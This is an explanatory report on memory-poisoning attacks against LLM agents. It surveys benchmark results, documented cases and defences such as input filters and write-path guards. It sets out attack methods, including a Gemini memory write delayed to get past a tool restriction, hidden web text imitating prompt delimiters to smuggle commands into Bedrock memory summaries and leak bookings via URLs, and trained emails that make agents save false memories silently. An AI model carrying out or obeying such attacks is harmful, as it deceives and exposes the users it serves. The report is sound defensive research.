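The table shows write success when the model managed its own memory, followed by end-to-end success on later requests about a related subject. The end-to-end figures come from a smaller set of tests, 100 for each model and type of goal. In these tests, a separate model chose the memories to retrieve.

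| Model | Speech: written | Speech: end to end | Actions: written | Actions: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 41% | 97% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 58% | 91.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 74% | 67% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 69% | 81% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 6.5% | 3% |

The models that stored the most poison weren't always the most influenced by it. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false preference but often answered normally anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the writing stage, and mainly when the goal was a harmful action. In 61% of the action cases where it stored nothing, it openly refused or pointed out that the document contained an injected instruction. When most other models stored nothing, they silently ignored the instruction, so the user wouldn't learn that the document was malicious.

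Whether a sleeper memory took effect depended largely on the subject of the request. On unrelated requests, the end-to-end success rate was at most 1% for what the agent said and 5% for what it did. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that poison works best when it looks like helpful context, such as a dietary need during a conversation about restaurants, so the model can serve the attacker while appearing to help the user.

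This protection depends on selective retrieval. When the researchers used embedding search over 40 to 60 memories and kept the top five, the search returned the planted action memories for 98–99% of unrelated requests, apparently because a rule about handling files or messages is similar to almost any request to an agent. The estimated end-to-end rate on unrelated actions then rose to 10–28% for the four models other than Claude.

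In some systems, a separate program, the memory manager, decides what to save. The one in this study received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the attack first had to get the false preference into the reply. For speech goals, the share of attacks that wrote to memory fell from 99.8% to 75% with GPT-5.5 and from 64% to 14% with Claude. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 as the memory manager saved the false preference in 24% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved it in 64%.

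The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The method therefore works on live products, but these figures don't measure how often it would work in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests.

### How long does the poison last?

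The MemoryDojo benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, follows agents through sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, which can show whether poison fades, spreads or keeps returning in a way that testing one later session can't. Its 155 sequences are built from office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The attacker acts only once, by adding text to the end of a single tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker's goals are simple ones that software can check, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 to the attacker or recommend a particular hotel.

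The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, and each sequence contained only one type of task. The last column of the table shows behavioural reach, the share of sequences with at least one affected task. Each arrow runs from the result for a basic payload to the result for one optimised for that memory system.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks that retrieved the basic poison | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected |
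|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 90% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 86% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |
| Letta | Core notes shown every time, plus searchable records | 65% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 33% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |

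Four of the five systems stored some form of the basic poison in about 98% or 99% of runs, so the differences between those four arose after the writing stage. Graphiti, for example, kept the full text of each session but returned only short facts drawn from it. In a banking case that the researchers inspected, the store contained the attacker's text word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. The fifth system, Mem0, stored the poison in only 61% of runs, possibly because its fact extraction discarded some of it.

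Even when the agent retrieved the basic poison during a task, it carried out the attacker's goal only about a quarter of the time, and 14% of the time with Mem0. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a retrieved memory may lack the harmful part. MemoryDojo counts fragments as retrievals, which may explain some of the gap between retrieving the poison and acting on it.

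Yang and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to optimise a payload. They gave it the attacker's goal and a description of how the memory system works. The model proposed a payload, received a report from practice runs on separate tasks, and tried again. The report showed whether the payload was lost during storage, was not retrieved later, or was retrieved but did not change the agent's behaviour.

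The researchers report that this increased the share of later tasks affected by the attack by about 2 to 31 percentage points, with the smallest increase in Graphiti and the largest in Letta. Letta's rate tripled, mostly because the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose from 24% to 64%.

Payloads optimised against Luna also worked on other models, but unevenly. With Letta, they affected 46% of later tasks on Luna, 35% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and only 5% on GPT-5.4-mini. With Memora, GPT-5.4-mini was the most vulnerable of the four models tested, at 49%.

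### Fading and crowding out

In longer sequences that mixed all four types of task, the poison's effect on later tasks faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the poison still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the poisoning, and Letta retrieved it in over half of those late tasks. Letta places its core notes in every prompt, so an entry in those notes reaches the model without having to rank highly in a search.

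The poison affected tasks of the type it targeted more often than other tasks. With Letta, it affected 38% of the targeted type and 6% of the others. With Graphiti, it affected 11% of the targeted type and none of the others. This fits what Pulipaka and colleagues found about related and unrelated requests.

Existing memories made the attack much weaker. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the poisoning, then ran the mixed sequences again. The share of later tasks affected fell to between 1.5% and 5% in four systems and to zero in Letta, where the poison had previously lasted longest. Retrieval of the poison in Letta dropped from 56% to 8%. The researchers suggest that Letta's older notes influence which new information enters its core memory.

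The low rates per task are less reassuring for an agent in constant use. With Memora, the poison affected 5% of later tasks in these tests, but 45% of sequences had at least one affected task. A single affected task may be enough for an attacker who wants a payment or a password.

### When the poison copies itself

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways poison can remain many sessions later. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry that dates from the original poisoning. In propagation, a later session writes the poison into a new or previously clean entry. For example, an agent might retrieve the instruction to pay the attacker, make the payment, and then record the payment as part of its work. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it sends for storage, so these copies come from what the agent said and did rather than from the memory system saving its own search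 results again.

With the basic payloads, 60–82% of the tasks that retrieved poison found only original entries, 1–8% found only copies, and the rest found both. Optimised payloads spread more, raising the share of poisoned retrievals that included a copy from 28% to 50%, averaged over the five systems.

The researchers suggest that several memories with the same instruction make it look like an established rule. That may be true, but obedience could also cause the repeated memories, since an agent that follows the poisoned instruction more often leaves more records of doing so. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

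Copies also make the damage harder to undo. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learned new skills from old ones. Removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Agents aren't very good at repairing their own poisoned memories either. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues gave each poisoned agent a general request to repair its memory, without naming the false entry. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86% of cases, but kept all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56%. The best combination of agent, model and memory system succeeded 93% of the time and the worst 21%.

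## Has memory poisoning happened in real products?

People have tried to poison the memories of real AI assistants, and the best-documented attempts came from marketers rather than criminals. At least 31 companies have used web links containing instructions for a reader's assistant to remember the company favourably. The other well-known cases are demonstrations in which security researchers poisoned their own accounts or test systems. None of the first-hand reports identifies anyone who lost money or data.

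### Companies that told assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had found 50 different prompts of this kind over 60 days while reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

The prompts usually sit behind a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt, so one click opens the assistant and submits the prompt. It asks for the summary the reader wanted, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts supplied whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to store.

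Microsoft demonstrated the method with a made-up website. After the click, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. Microsoft illustrated the possible harm with invented examples, such as a finance chief who signs an expensive cloud contract because a poisoned assistant recommended the supplier.

The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

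The count could also miss many links. It comes from email, while the buttons are mostly on websites. Microsoft advises defenders to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". If its own researchers searched the same way, they would have missed any link that praised a company without using such words.

OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that overstates the number of companies responsible. It gives the number as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

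Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that create these buttons, including a code package called CiteMET. Their makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory, much as makers of older tools promised higher search rankings. Website owners can install one as a plugin, which helps explain why ordinary businesses used the technique.

In response, Microsoft points to protections in its Copilot assistant, including filters for known prompt injections, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, and a page where users can view and delete memories. The company also says that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked, but gives no success rates from before or after the changes.

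Separating instructions from outside content may be harder here than with a poisoned document. The link fills in the user's input box, so the command to remember the company looks like something the user typed. The assistant would have to keep track of which words came from a link.

### A false biography in Gemini

*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 Embrace The Red blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on the long-term memory that Google had recently given paying users of its Gemini assistant. Rehberger had earlier manipulated ChatGPT's memory. Gemini generally wouldn't use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted material, and this protection seemed to cover the tool that saves memories. Rehberger got around it by delaying the write until the user's next message.

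Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. Instructions at the start of the document made Gemini add a condition to the end of its summary, telling it to save certain facts about the user if he answered "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary then ended with a question that invited one of those answers. When Rehberger said yes, Gemini saved the facts as though he had asked it to. Dash and colleagues later tested this method as conditional command insertion.

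Gemini stored a nickname for Rehberger and recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth is flat. When he asked how old he was, Gemini answered from the planted memory.

A careful user would have had two chances to notice. Gemini's visible reply included the condition, and when Gemini used the memory tool, it displayed a notice with a link to the saved information. Rehberger expects the condition to become easier to miss as assistants handle longer texts and write longer replies.

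Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The post doesn't mention a fix, though the product team may still have decided to make one. Rehberger objected that even a rare attack could do significant harm to the person it hit, and he recommended that Gemini ask users before saving a memory.

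Google's rating is easier to accept for a chatbot than for an agent. A false memory of the user's age is mostly a nuisance if the assistant can only talk, but a false payment preference could cost the user money if the assistant can also make payments. Pulipaka and colleagues later showed a similar weakness in ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi by planting false memories through their public websites.

### A travel assistant that leaked bookings

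In October 2025, Royce Lu and Jay Chen showed how a planted memory could leak private data. Their report for Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, describes an attack on a travel assistant they had built themselves with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making AI agents. The assistant could book trips and read websites, and it kept a separate memory for each user.

In their scenario, the attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link. The page lists national parks and nearby airports, with the attacker's instructions hidden below the list. The assistant answers the user's question about the parks normally, because the instructions target a later step.

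When the session ends, Bedrock uses a language model to summarise the conversation, including the text of the web page, for long-term memory. Lu and Chen made the hidden text imitate the markers that separate the conversation from Amazon's instructions, so the model treated part of the page as an instruction for writing the summary. It recorded the attacker's commands under an invented heading, as if they were a goal of the session. Amazon's standard summarising prompt also told the model never to leave out a detail, which probably helped the attack.

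Several days later, the user returned to book a flight. Bedrock had placed the summary among the assistant's standing instructions, where text strongly influences the model. The assistant booked the flight, and the user saw only the confirmation. The assistant also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by putting them in a web address and opening that address with its web-reading tool.

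Amazon welcomed the research but didn't announce a change. It told Lu and Chen that customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on features Bedrock already offered, particularly its Guardrails filter for prompt attacks. The researchers had left Guardrails off. They agreed that the features could stop this attack, and they described the problem as a general weakness of language models rather than a flaw in Bedrock.

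Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 doesn't report results with the protections on, or how often the attack worked without them. The demonstration shows that a default summariser can carry a command from a web page into later sessions, but it provides little evidence of how exposed Amazon's customers were. Palo Alto Networks also sells software to detect such attacks, and recommends it alongside Amazon's in the report.

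### One email and no click

The attacks on Gemini and Bedrock needed the user to upload a document or provide a link. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) presents MemGhost, an attack that needs only one email. The email makes the agent save a false fact or preference without mentioning it to the user. The attack suits personal agents such as OpenClaw, which can check an inbox on a schedule while the user is away.

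This attacker can't see how the agent reacts or send an improved version, so the researchers trained a small language model to write the emails in advance. They built a stand-in agent on their own computers for the model to practise on, and rewarded the model when the stand-in stored the false memory without mentioning it. The trained model then wrote one email for each of 56 new test cases.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the memory, didn't reveal it in its reply and acted on it in a later session. This standard is stricter than MPBench's, which doesn't depend on whether the user would notice. The table compares MemGhost with a plain command to save the same memory silently.

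| Model | Plain command, scheduled check | MemGhost, scheduled check | MemGhost, user asks for a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 80% | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11% | 79% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% | 91% | 77% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5% | 75% | 43% |

Four other kinds of hand-written email also failed every time on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A crude command may therefore be enough for some models, while an attacker emailing the more resistant ones needs better wording. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the poison 98% of the time. Its score in the last column is low because it tended to include its private reasoning in the reply, which revealed the attack, and not because it resisted.

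The attack depends heavily on the agent not telling the user what it did. When the user also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to under 2% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, and from 48% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 still wrote the false memory in 68% of cases, but usually disclosed doing so.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran all their tests in isolated environments with invented users, so nobody was harmed. The tests began with the email already in the inbox and didn't include spam filters, which they argue an attacker could get past with a hijacked account or a mailing list. The Claude figures come from an agent they built with Anthropic's development kit, not from a finished Anthropic product. They promise in the paper to inform the developers of the affected systems before publication, but the paper includes no response from the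 developers.

### An invented travel company

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a threat model published by the security company Forcepoint, received wide coverage in August 2026, although it involved no attack on a real product. It describes a hypothetical assistant that reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The browser tool extracts the hidden text along with the visible text, and the assistant saves the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

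A person and an assistant can open the same web page and get different text, because the program that prepares its text for the model may ignore how the page looks on screen.

Faizan also provides a short simulation, which he describes as a concept rather than a full attack. It contains no language model, and the simulated agent finds memories by searching for fixed phrases that the invented page contains. The simulation can show how a false entry would travel from a page to an answer, but not how likely a real assistant is to save one. Faizan tested no product, so no vendor had anything to fix. He proposes scoring each memory for risk before an agent trusts it.

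Some coverage overstated the evidence. TechRadar claimed in the headline of *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* that the false memories last for months, but Faizan's scenario is fictional and covers one month. Long retention is possible, since Bedrock lets developers keep memories for up to 365 days, but the simulation doesn't measure how long false memories last.

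### How these cases differ from the laboratory attacks

None of these cases uses an optimised trigger like AgentPoison's. The Bedrock attack didn't need one, because the summary was included in every new session. If an assistant searches its memories instead, a false entry about a travel company can come up because the user asks about travel.

Ordinary statements also survive rewording better than strings of unusual tokens do. In Gowda's test, Mem0's rewriting reduced AgentPoison's retrieval to zero. But when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the agents' memory files with Mem0, MemGhost still succeeded in 85.7% of scheduled checks on both OpenClaw and HERMES.

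The attackers in these cases get their text into the victim's own session so, unlike MINJA's attacker, they don't need to share a memory with the victim. Keeping each user's memory separate limited the damage in the Bedrock demonstration to one user, but it didn't prevent the attack.

Most of these attacks need the victim's help. The links Microsoft reported require a click, Rehberger's document needed an upload and a reply, and the Bedrock attack needed someone to submit a link. This makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it may not reduce the number of successful attacks much, because a company can put the same button on every page of its website and wait for visitors to click.

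The planted text that Microsoft found was also fairly easy to recognise, because every prompt included wording about remembering something or using it in future conversations. But a search for suspicious phrases will mostly find attacks that contain them, so these examples can't show how common subtler poisoning is.

Later news coverage still dealt mainly with research. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four attacks on agents that research teams had published within about ten days in July. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still presented memory poisoning as a danger that researchers were warning about. The lack of named victims in these reports is only modestly reassuring, because someone who receives a slightly biased recommendation has little reason to suspect the assistant's memory or report a problem.

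## Why do filters on incoming text miss plausible poison?

Filters on incoming text miss plausible poison because most of them look for instructions, and plausible poison contains none. People often assume that a filter against prompt injection will also stop memory poisoning, since both attacks arrive in text that the agent reads. Dash and colleagues dispute this. They argue that defences belong on the write path, meaning every step between the decision to remember something and its storage, and not at the input boundary, where outside text enters the model's context. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

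1. Filters at the input boundary look for signs of an instruction.
2. Weak-signal poison contains no instruction.
3. Its harm shows only in a comparison with what the agent is authorised to store and do.
4. Therefore, the check belongs on the write path.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that works on people. Detecting such an attack in incoming text is then as hard as detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the context to do it.

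### What four filters look for

Dash and colleagues tested the first two premises on four filters that researchers had built against prompt injection.

PIGuard, which Li and Liu (2024) describe under its earlier name, *InjecGuard*, is a small classifier that labels a text as harmless or as an injection. They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. Older classifiers had learned to react to single words, so they could flag a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning. To correct this, Li and Liu fed their trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it labeled as injections. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and added them to the training data.

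CommandSans (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) goes through a text token by token and deletes any instruction addressed to an AI system. It leaves instructions to people alone, such as a request to post a form. It doesn't assess whether an instruction is malicious, because its designers start from the principle that data shouldn't contain commands at all.

DataFilter is a larger model that takes the user's request and the outside text, and returns the text with the injected parts removed. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) base it on the observation that injections, however varied, "are all commanded by imperative sentences". A planted fact is a counterexample because it contains no instruction.

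*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that needs no special training. It asks a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injected prompt and, if so, which words are injected, and software then deletes those words. The model can also detect a passage that departs from the user's task without any obvious marker, so PromptArmor looks for slightly more than commands. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, it missed fewer than 1% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean texts when it used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini.

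### What they caught

All four filters did much worse on Dash and colleagues' MPBench, particularly on weak-signal attacks. Each arrow in the table points from the original filter to a version the researchers retrained or adapted for memory poisoning. They report no retrained version of DataFilter.

| Filter | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
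| PIGuard | 51.67% → 48.33% | 18.34% → 46.66% | 0.33% → 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% → 72.78% | 28.34% → 43.33% | 45.00% → 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% → 74.45% | 42.50% → 42.34% | 1.00% → 2.67% |

The original PromptArmor had the best balance, but it still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. In this test it ran on Llama-3.1-70B. Shi and colleagues found that on AgentDojo, PromptArmor missed 16% of injections with GPT-3.5 and 0.1% with GPT-4.1, so a newer model might have done better on MPBench too.

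The high false-alarm rates for CommandSans and DataFilter may overstate the damage. Both tools delete words instead of blocking the whole text, and in their designers' tests they did little harm to agents' ordinary work. If any deletion counted as a false alarm, a rate of 45% means that the tool deleted something from 45% of the harmless texts, but it may have deleted only a few words from each. Some of the harmless texts in MPBench also lead to memories that the user has authorised, and these texts may contain the kind of instruction that the tools are designed to remove.

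The filters still caught some weak-signal poison, even though it is supposed to look like legitimate text. One likely reason is that much of it contains suspicious details. In the examples that Dash and colleagues print, a false fact or precedent often comes with an unfamiliar web address or advice to skip a security step. A filter can react to these details without finding a command.

Lowering the threshold for a flag helps only if the filter has low confidence in its verdicts on the texts it misses. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (2026) examines prompt injections disguised as professional advice, such as an analyst's recommendation to sell a stock. A Llama model used as the detector missed 122 of them and labelled 118 of those clean with high confidence. A Gemini model missed 60 and labelled 58 of those clean with high confidence. An operator who sent only the uncertain cases to a person would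 have found almost none of the missed attacks.

Perplexity filters, which did little against PoisonedRAG or AgentPoison, find nothing odd in plausible poison either.

### Did retraining help?

Retraining PIGuard cut the gap between the two kinds of attack from 33 percentage points to less than two. Dash and colleagues call this the best balance among the retrained filters. But the gap shrank partly because PIGuard got worse at catching strong-signal attacks, and after retraining it missed more than half of each kind. Its false alarms also rose sixteenfold.

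The researchers conclude that the weakness is structural and does not depend on a filter's model or training data. PromptArmor's results fit that view, since adapting it lowered its detection of commands and left its detection of weak-signal poison unchanged. CommandSans's results fit less well, because retraining raised its weak-signal detection by half and cut its false alarms by four-fifths, a substantial improvement even though the result is still poor.

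All three retrained filters caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, although the smallest had 86 million parameters and the largest 70 billion. This looks like a limit on what such filters can catch, but it could apply only to this benchmark, if a little under half of its weak-signal texts contain a clue that a filter can learn.

### Ten poisoned texts in ten thousand

How useful a filter's flags are depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on the filter's detection rate. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 outside texts, and ten of them are weak-signal poison. A filter with the original PromptArmor's rates catches 42.5% of the ten, or about four. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless texts, or about 100. Only about four of the operator's roughly 104 flags are real, and about six poisoned texts get through.

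In general, if π is the share of incoming texts that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = d·π / (d·π + f·(1 − π)).

Here, only about 4% of the flags would be real. Even a filter that caught all ten poisoned texts would raise about 110 flags, of which only 9% would be real. For half the flags to be real at the 42.5% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, or one false alarm for every 2,350 harmless texts.

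The same arithmetic makes PIGuard's retraining look worse. Before retraining, PIGuard would have caught about two of the ten poisoned texts and raised 33 false alarms. Afterwards, it would have caught nearly five and raised more than 530. The share of its flags that were correct would have dropped from about one in 19 to one in 115.

The figure of ten in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real share will vary widely between agents. PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Most of the rates in the table match whole-number counts from 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts, so the 1% probably comes from just three false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%, which would mean about 25 to 300 flags.

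Studies of ordinary prompt injection have found the same problem with much better detectors. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one classifier ranked injections above harmless texts almost perfectly. When one text in ten was an injection, 89% of the texts it flagged were injections, but this fell to 7% when one in a thousand was. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The study also found that the kind of harmless cases in a test affects the result as much as the rarity of attacks does. A false-alarm rate measured on MPBench's harmless texts may therefore be a poor guide to the rate at, say, a company's help desk, where staff often write about passwords and permissions.

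The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged text. If the system drops it, losing 1% of harmless texts may be acceptable. If a person has to review every flag, about 24 of every 25 reviews will find nothing wrong, and the reviewer may soon stop looking carefully. *PromptShield* (2025), an earlier study of injection detectors, therefore treats a low false-alarm rate as more important than catching every attack.

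### Would the same filter do better on the write path?

The first three premises are fairly sound, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from them. A filter that fails because the text contains nothing suspicious will fail just as badly when it checks the same text a few steps later.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) directly tests a filter on incoming text in Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's company. Just before storing any entry, Aegis checks its structure, searches it for secrets such as passwords, and applies rules for spotting injections. It also uses a language model to judge text from untrusted sources.

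Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark on long chat histories, and had a model write three short exchanges stating a false answer to each. In one case, the user had 20 playlists on a music service, and the false answer was 15. The exchanges contained no commands, and nobody had optimised them. The screen refused none of the 360. They made up 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

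The screen caught 83% of a standard set of commands hidden in tool outputs, so it wasn't simply weak. But that figure somewhat overstates how well it detects injections. The stages before the language model caught 62%, all through the search for secrets, which reacted to strings that looked like credentials. The rules written to spot injections caught none. The paper's abstract pairs the 83% with a 1.5% false-alarm rate on harmless texts full of suspicious words, but that rate covers only the stages before the language model. With the model included, the rate was 3.5%.

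Karunanidhi argues that no screen limited to the text could have done better, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text. The experiment can't prove this, since it covers only one memory system and one kind of poison. But when the only error in a sentence is the number 15, it's hard to see how a better classifier could detect it from the text alone.

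### The information a guard needs

A guard on the write path can do better than an input filter if it also has information that the text doesn't contain. The most useful kinds seem to be where the text came from, what the agent is supposed to remember, and what it already remembers.

MPBench includes a false network policy that tells people to re-enter their passwords on the attacker's website. Its wording shows little sign of an attack, but the claim becomes suspicious if the guard has a record that it came from an outside document and not from the company's own administrators. A write policy could block the claim without checking whether it is true, because an assistant that books meetings doesn't need to store where people should enter passwords.

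In Karunanidhi's test, the store already held the conversation with the correct number of playlists, so a guard that compared the new entry with existing memories would have found a conflict. It still couldn't have determined which number was right, since people sometimes delete playlists. And a false statement would pass all three checks if it was the first on its subject, fit the policy and came from a source the agent had reason to trust.

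When a web page enters the context, the system can identify the page, but it may no longer be able to by the time it stores a memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this loss of origin "laundering." When an agent writes a note about a malicious page in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own work. The same thing happens when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text, or when several planted texts appear to confirm one another.

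Louck built a formal model of an agent's memory and used a program to check every state the model could reach. When the rule for trusting an entry depended on its content, or on a record of its history that rewriting could break, the program found a successful attack in three steps: store the untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it. The program also found a violation when the system didn't fix each entry's origin at the time of writing. The model had only three memory slots and at most two sessions, but one counterexample is enough to show that such a rule can fail. Louck assumes that the system labels each source correctly on arrival, so protecting writes still depends on work done at the input boundary.

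This changes the argument more than it refutes it. The write path is a good place for a check because the check can use the exact wording about to be stored, its source, the write policy and the existing memories. Without that information, a check gains very little from being placed there.

A filter on the write path does gain something from seeing fewer texts. Suppose the agent in the earlier example stores 5% of the harmless texts it reads, an invented figure, and 64.5% of planted facts, as HERMES did in MPBench. About 500 harmless texts and six poisoned ones then reach the write path. With the same error rates, the filter would catch about three of the six and raise five false alarms, so roughly one flag in three would be real. This improvement comes entirely from the agent storing poison at a higher rate than harmless text. With a more careful agent, the improvement would be smaller,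 but there would also be less poison to catch.

### Poison that the filter misses and the agent ignores

OpenClaw rarely stored the planted facts in MPBench, so the facts that filters miss most easily were a minor threat to it. A defender who looked only at the filters' detection rates would overestimate the danger from these facts.

This didn't extend to all weak-signal poison. OpenClaw stored false precedents more often than explicit commands, so a cautious agent can evidently reject one kind of plausible text and accept another.

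Dash and colleagues cite the contrast between OpenClaw and HERMES to support their first recommendation, to write narrower policies on what an agent may save. The recommendation is sensible, but the contrast supports it only weakly, because the two agents also summarise and load their memories differently. The researchers also measured the filters separately from the agents, so their results don't show whether the texts that get past a filter are the ones an agent tends to store.

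The premises also support a different defence. OpenAI takes much the same view of input filters and concludes that developers should limit what a deceived agent can do. A separate safeguard in ChatGPT is meant to detect when it is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either ask the user to confirm or block the transfer. Such a control could stop data theft even after a false memory has been stored, but it wouldn't stop the agent from recommending the wrong hotel.

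### Why keep a filter at all?

A filter that misses plausible poison can still remove much of the cruder kind, which is often more harmful. On HERMES, explicit commands succeeded end to end in about 37% of attempts and planted facts in 27%. If PromptArmor screened the incoming text, and the attacks it missed were as effective as the rest, those rates would fall to about 6% and 16%. In the benchmark *MemPoison*, a filter made for prompt injection cut the share of corrupted answers from 63% to 28%.

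Crude attacks, such as the prompts Microsoft collected from companies' web links, are also the ones people have found in the wild. Even if an injected command never reaches memory, it can do damage within a single session by making an agent send a file or run code. A guard that examines only proposed memories would miss that attack.

Some filters are also very fast. In Karunanidhi's measurements, the stages of Aegis that don't use a language model took tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the larger classifiers. A system can run these fast checks on everything and save the slower ones for entries it is about to store. Das and colleagues, who built one of the filters in the MPBench test, also say that the most robust defence often combines several layers.

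If a filter is one layer among several, it may be better to leave it specialised. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its detection rate on strong-signal attacks by ten percentage points and did not improve it on weak-signal ones.

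## How does a guard on the write path work?

A guard on the write path is software that checks each proposed memory against its source, the write policy and the agent's existing memories. It then stores the memory, rejects it, quarantines it or asks a person.

An invented example shows what each check adds. An employee asks a company's assistant to compare office furniture suppliers. In the middle of an ordinary paragraph about billing, one supplier's web page includes the false claim that the company's policy is to pay this supplier without a second approval. The claim contains no command, so an input filter lets the page through. The assistant treats the claim as a company policy worth remembering and proposes to save it.

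### Labelling the source

When the browser tool returns the page, the program that runs the agent should attach a label with the page's address, the time and the name of the tool, because the model can't reliably supply this information later. The guard has both this label and the sentence that will go into memory. An input filter could read the same label, but it runs before the assistant has written the sentence.

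Connecting the two is harder than it sounds. The assistant will probably save a short note in its own words, which causes the loss of origin that Louck called laundering. A guard can prevent it by ignoring the wording and giving each new entry m the lowest trust level of anything the model could see while writing it:

trust(m) = min { trust(s) : s was in the context when the model wrote m }.

Repeatedly rewording the claim can't raise that value. But once the assistant has opened one web page, the rule treats everything it saves for the rest of the session as web text, including what the employee said.

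Source isolation makes the labels more precise. One model call reads only the web page and proposes memories from it, while another reads only the employee's messages, so each proposed entry has a single source. Isolation also stops the page from influencing what the agent saves about the employee. Dash and colleagues identify such influence as a danger whenever several sources share a context. But neither call can save a conclusion that depends on both sources.

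Labels also have to survive later changes to the stored notes. If the system merges a note from the web with one from the employee, the merged note needs both labels. Lin and colleagues point out that how well anyone can check this depends on the form of the memory. An auditor can compare a written summary with its sources, but some experimental systems keep memories as a matrix of numbers that changes with every update. To correct a false fact in such a matrix, the auditor needs evidence of which updates produced it.

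### Checking the write policy

A write policy lists what the agent may save and from which sources. This assistant might save prices from web pages and preferences from the employee, but payment rules only from the finance department's documents. The policy blocks the planted sentence because it is a payment rule from a web page. This check relies on the agent's job and the source's authority, neither of which an input filter can determine from the page's text.

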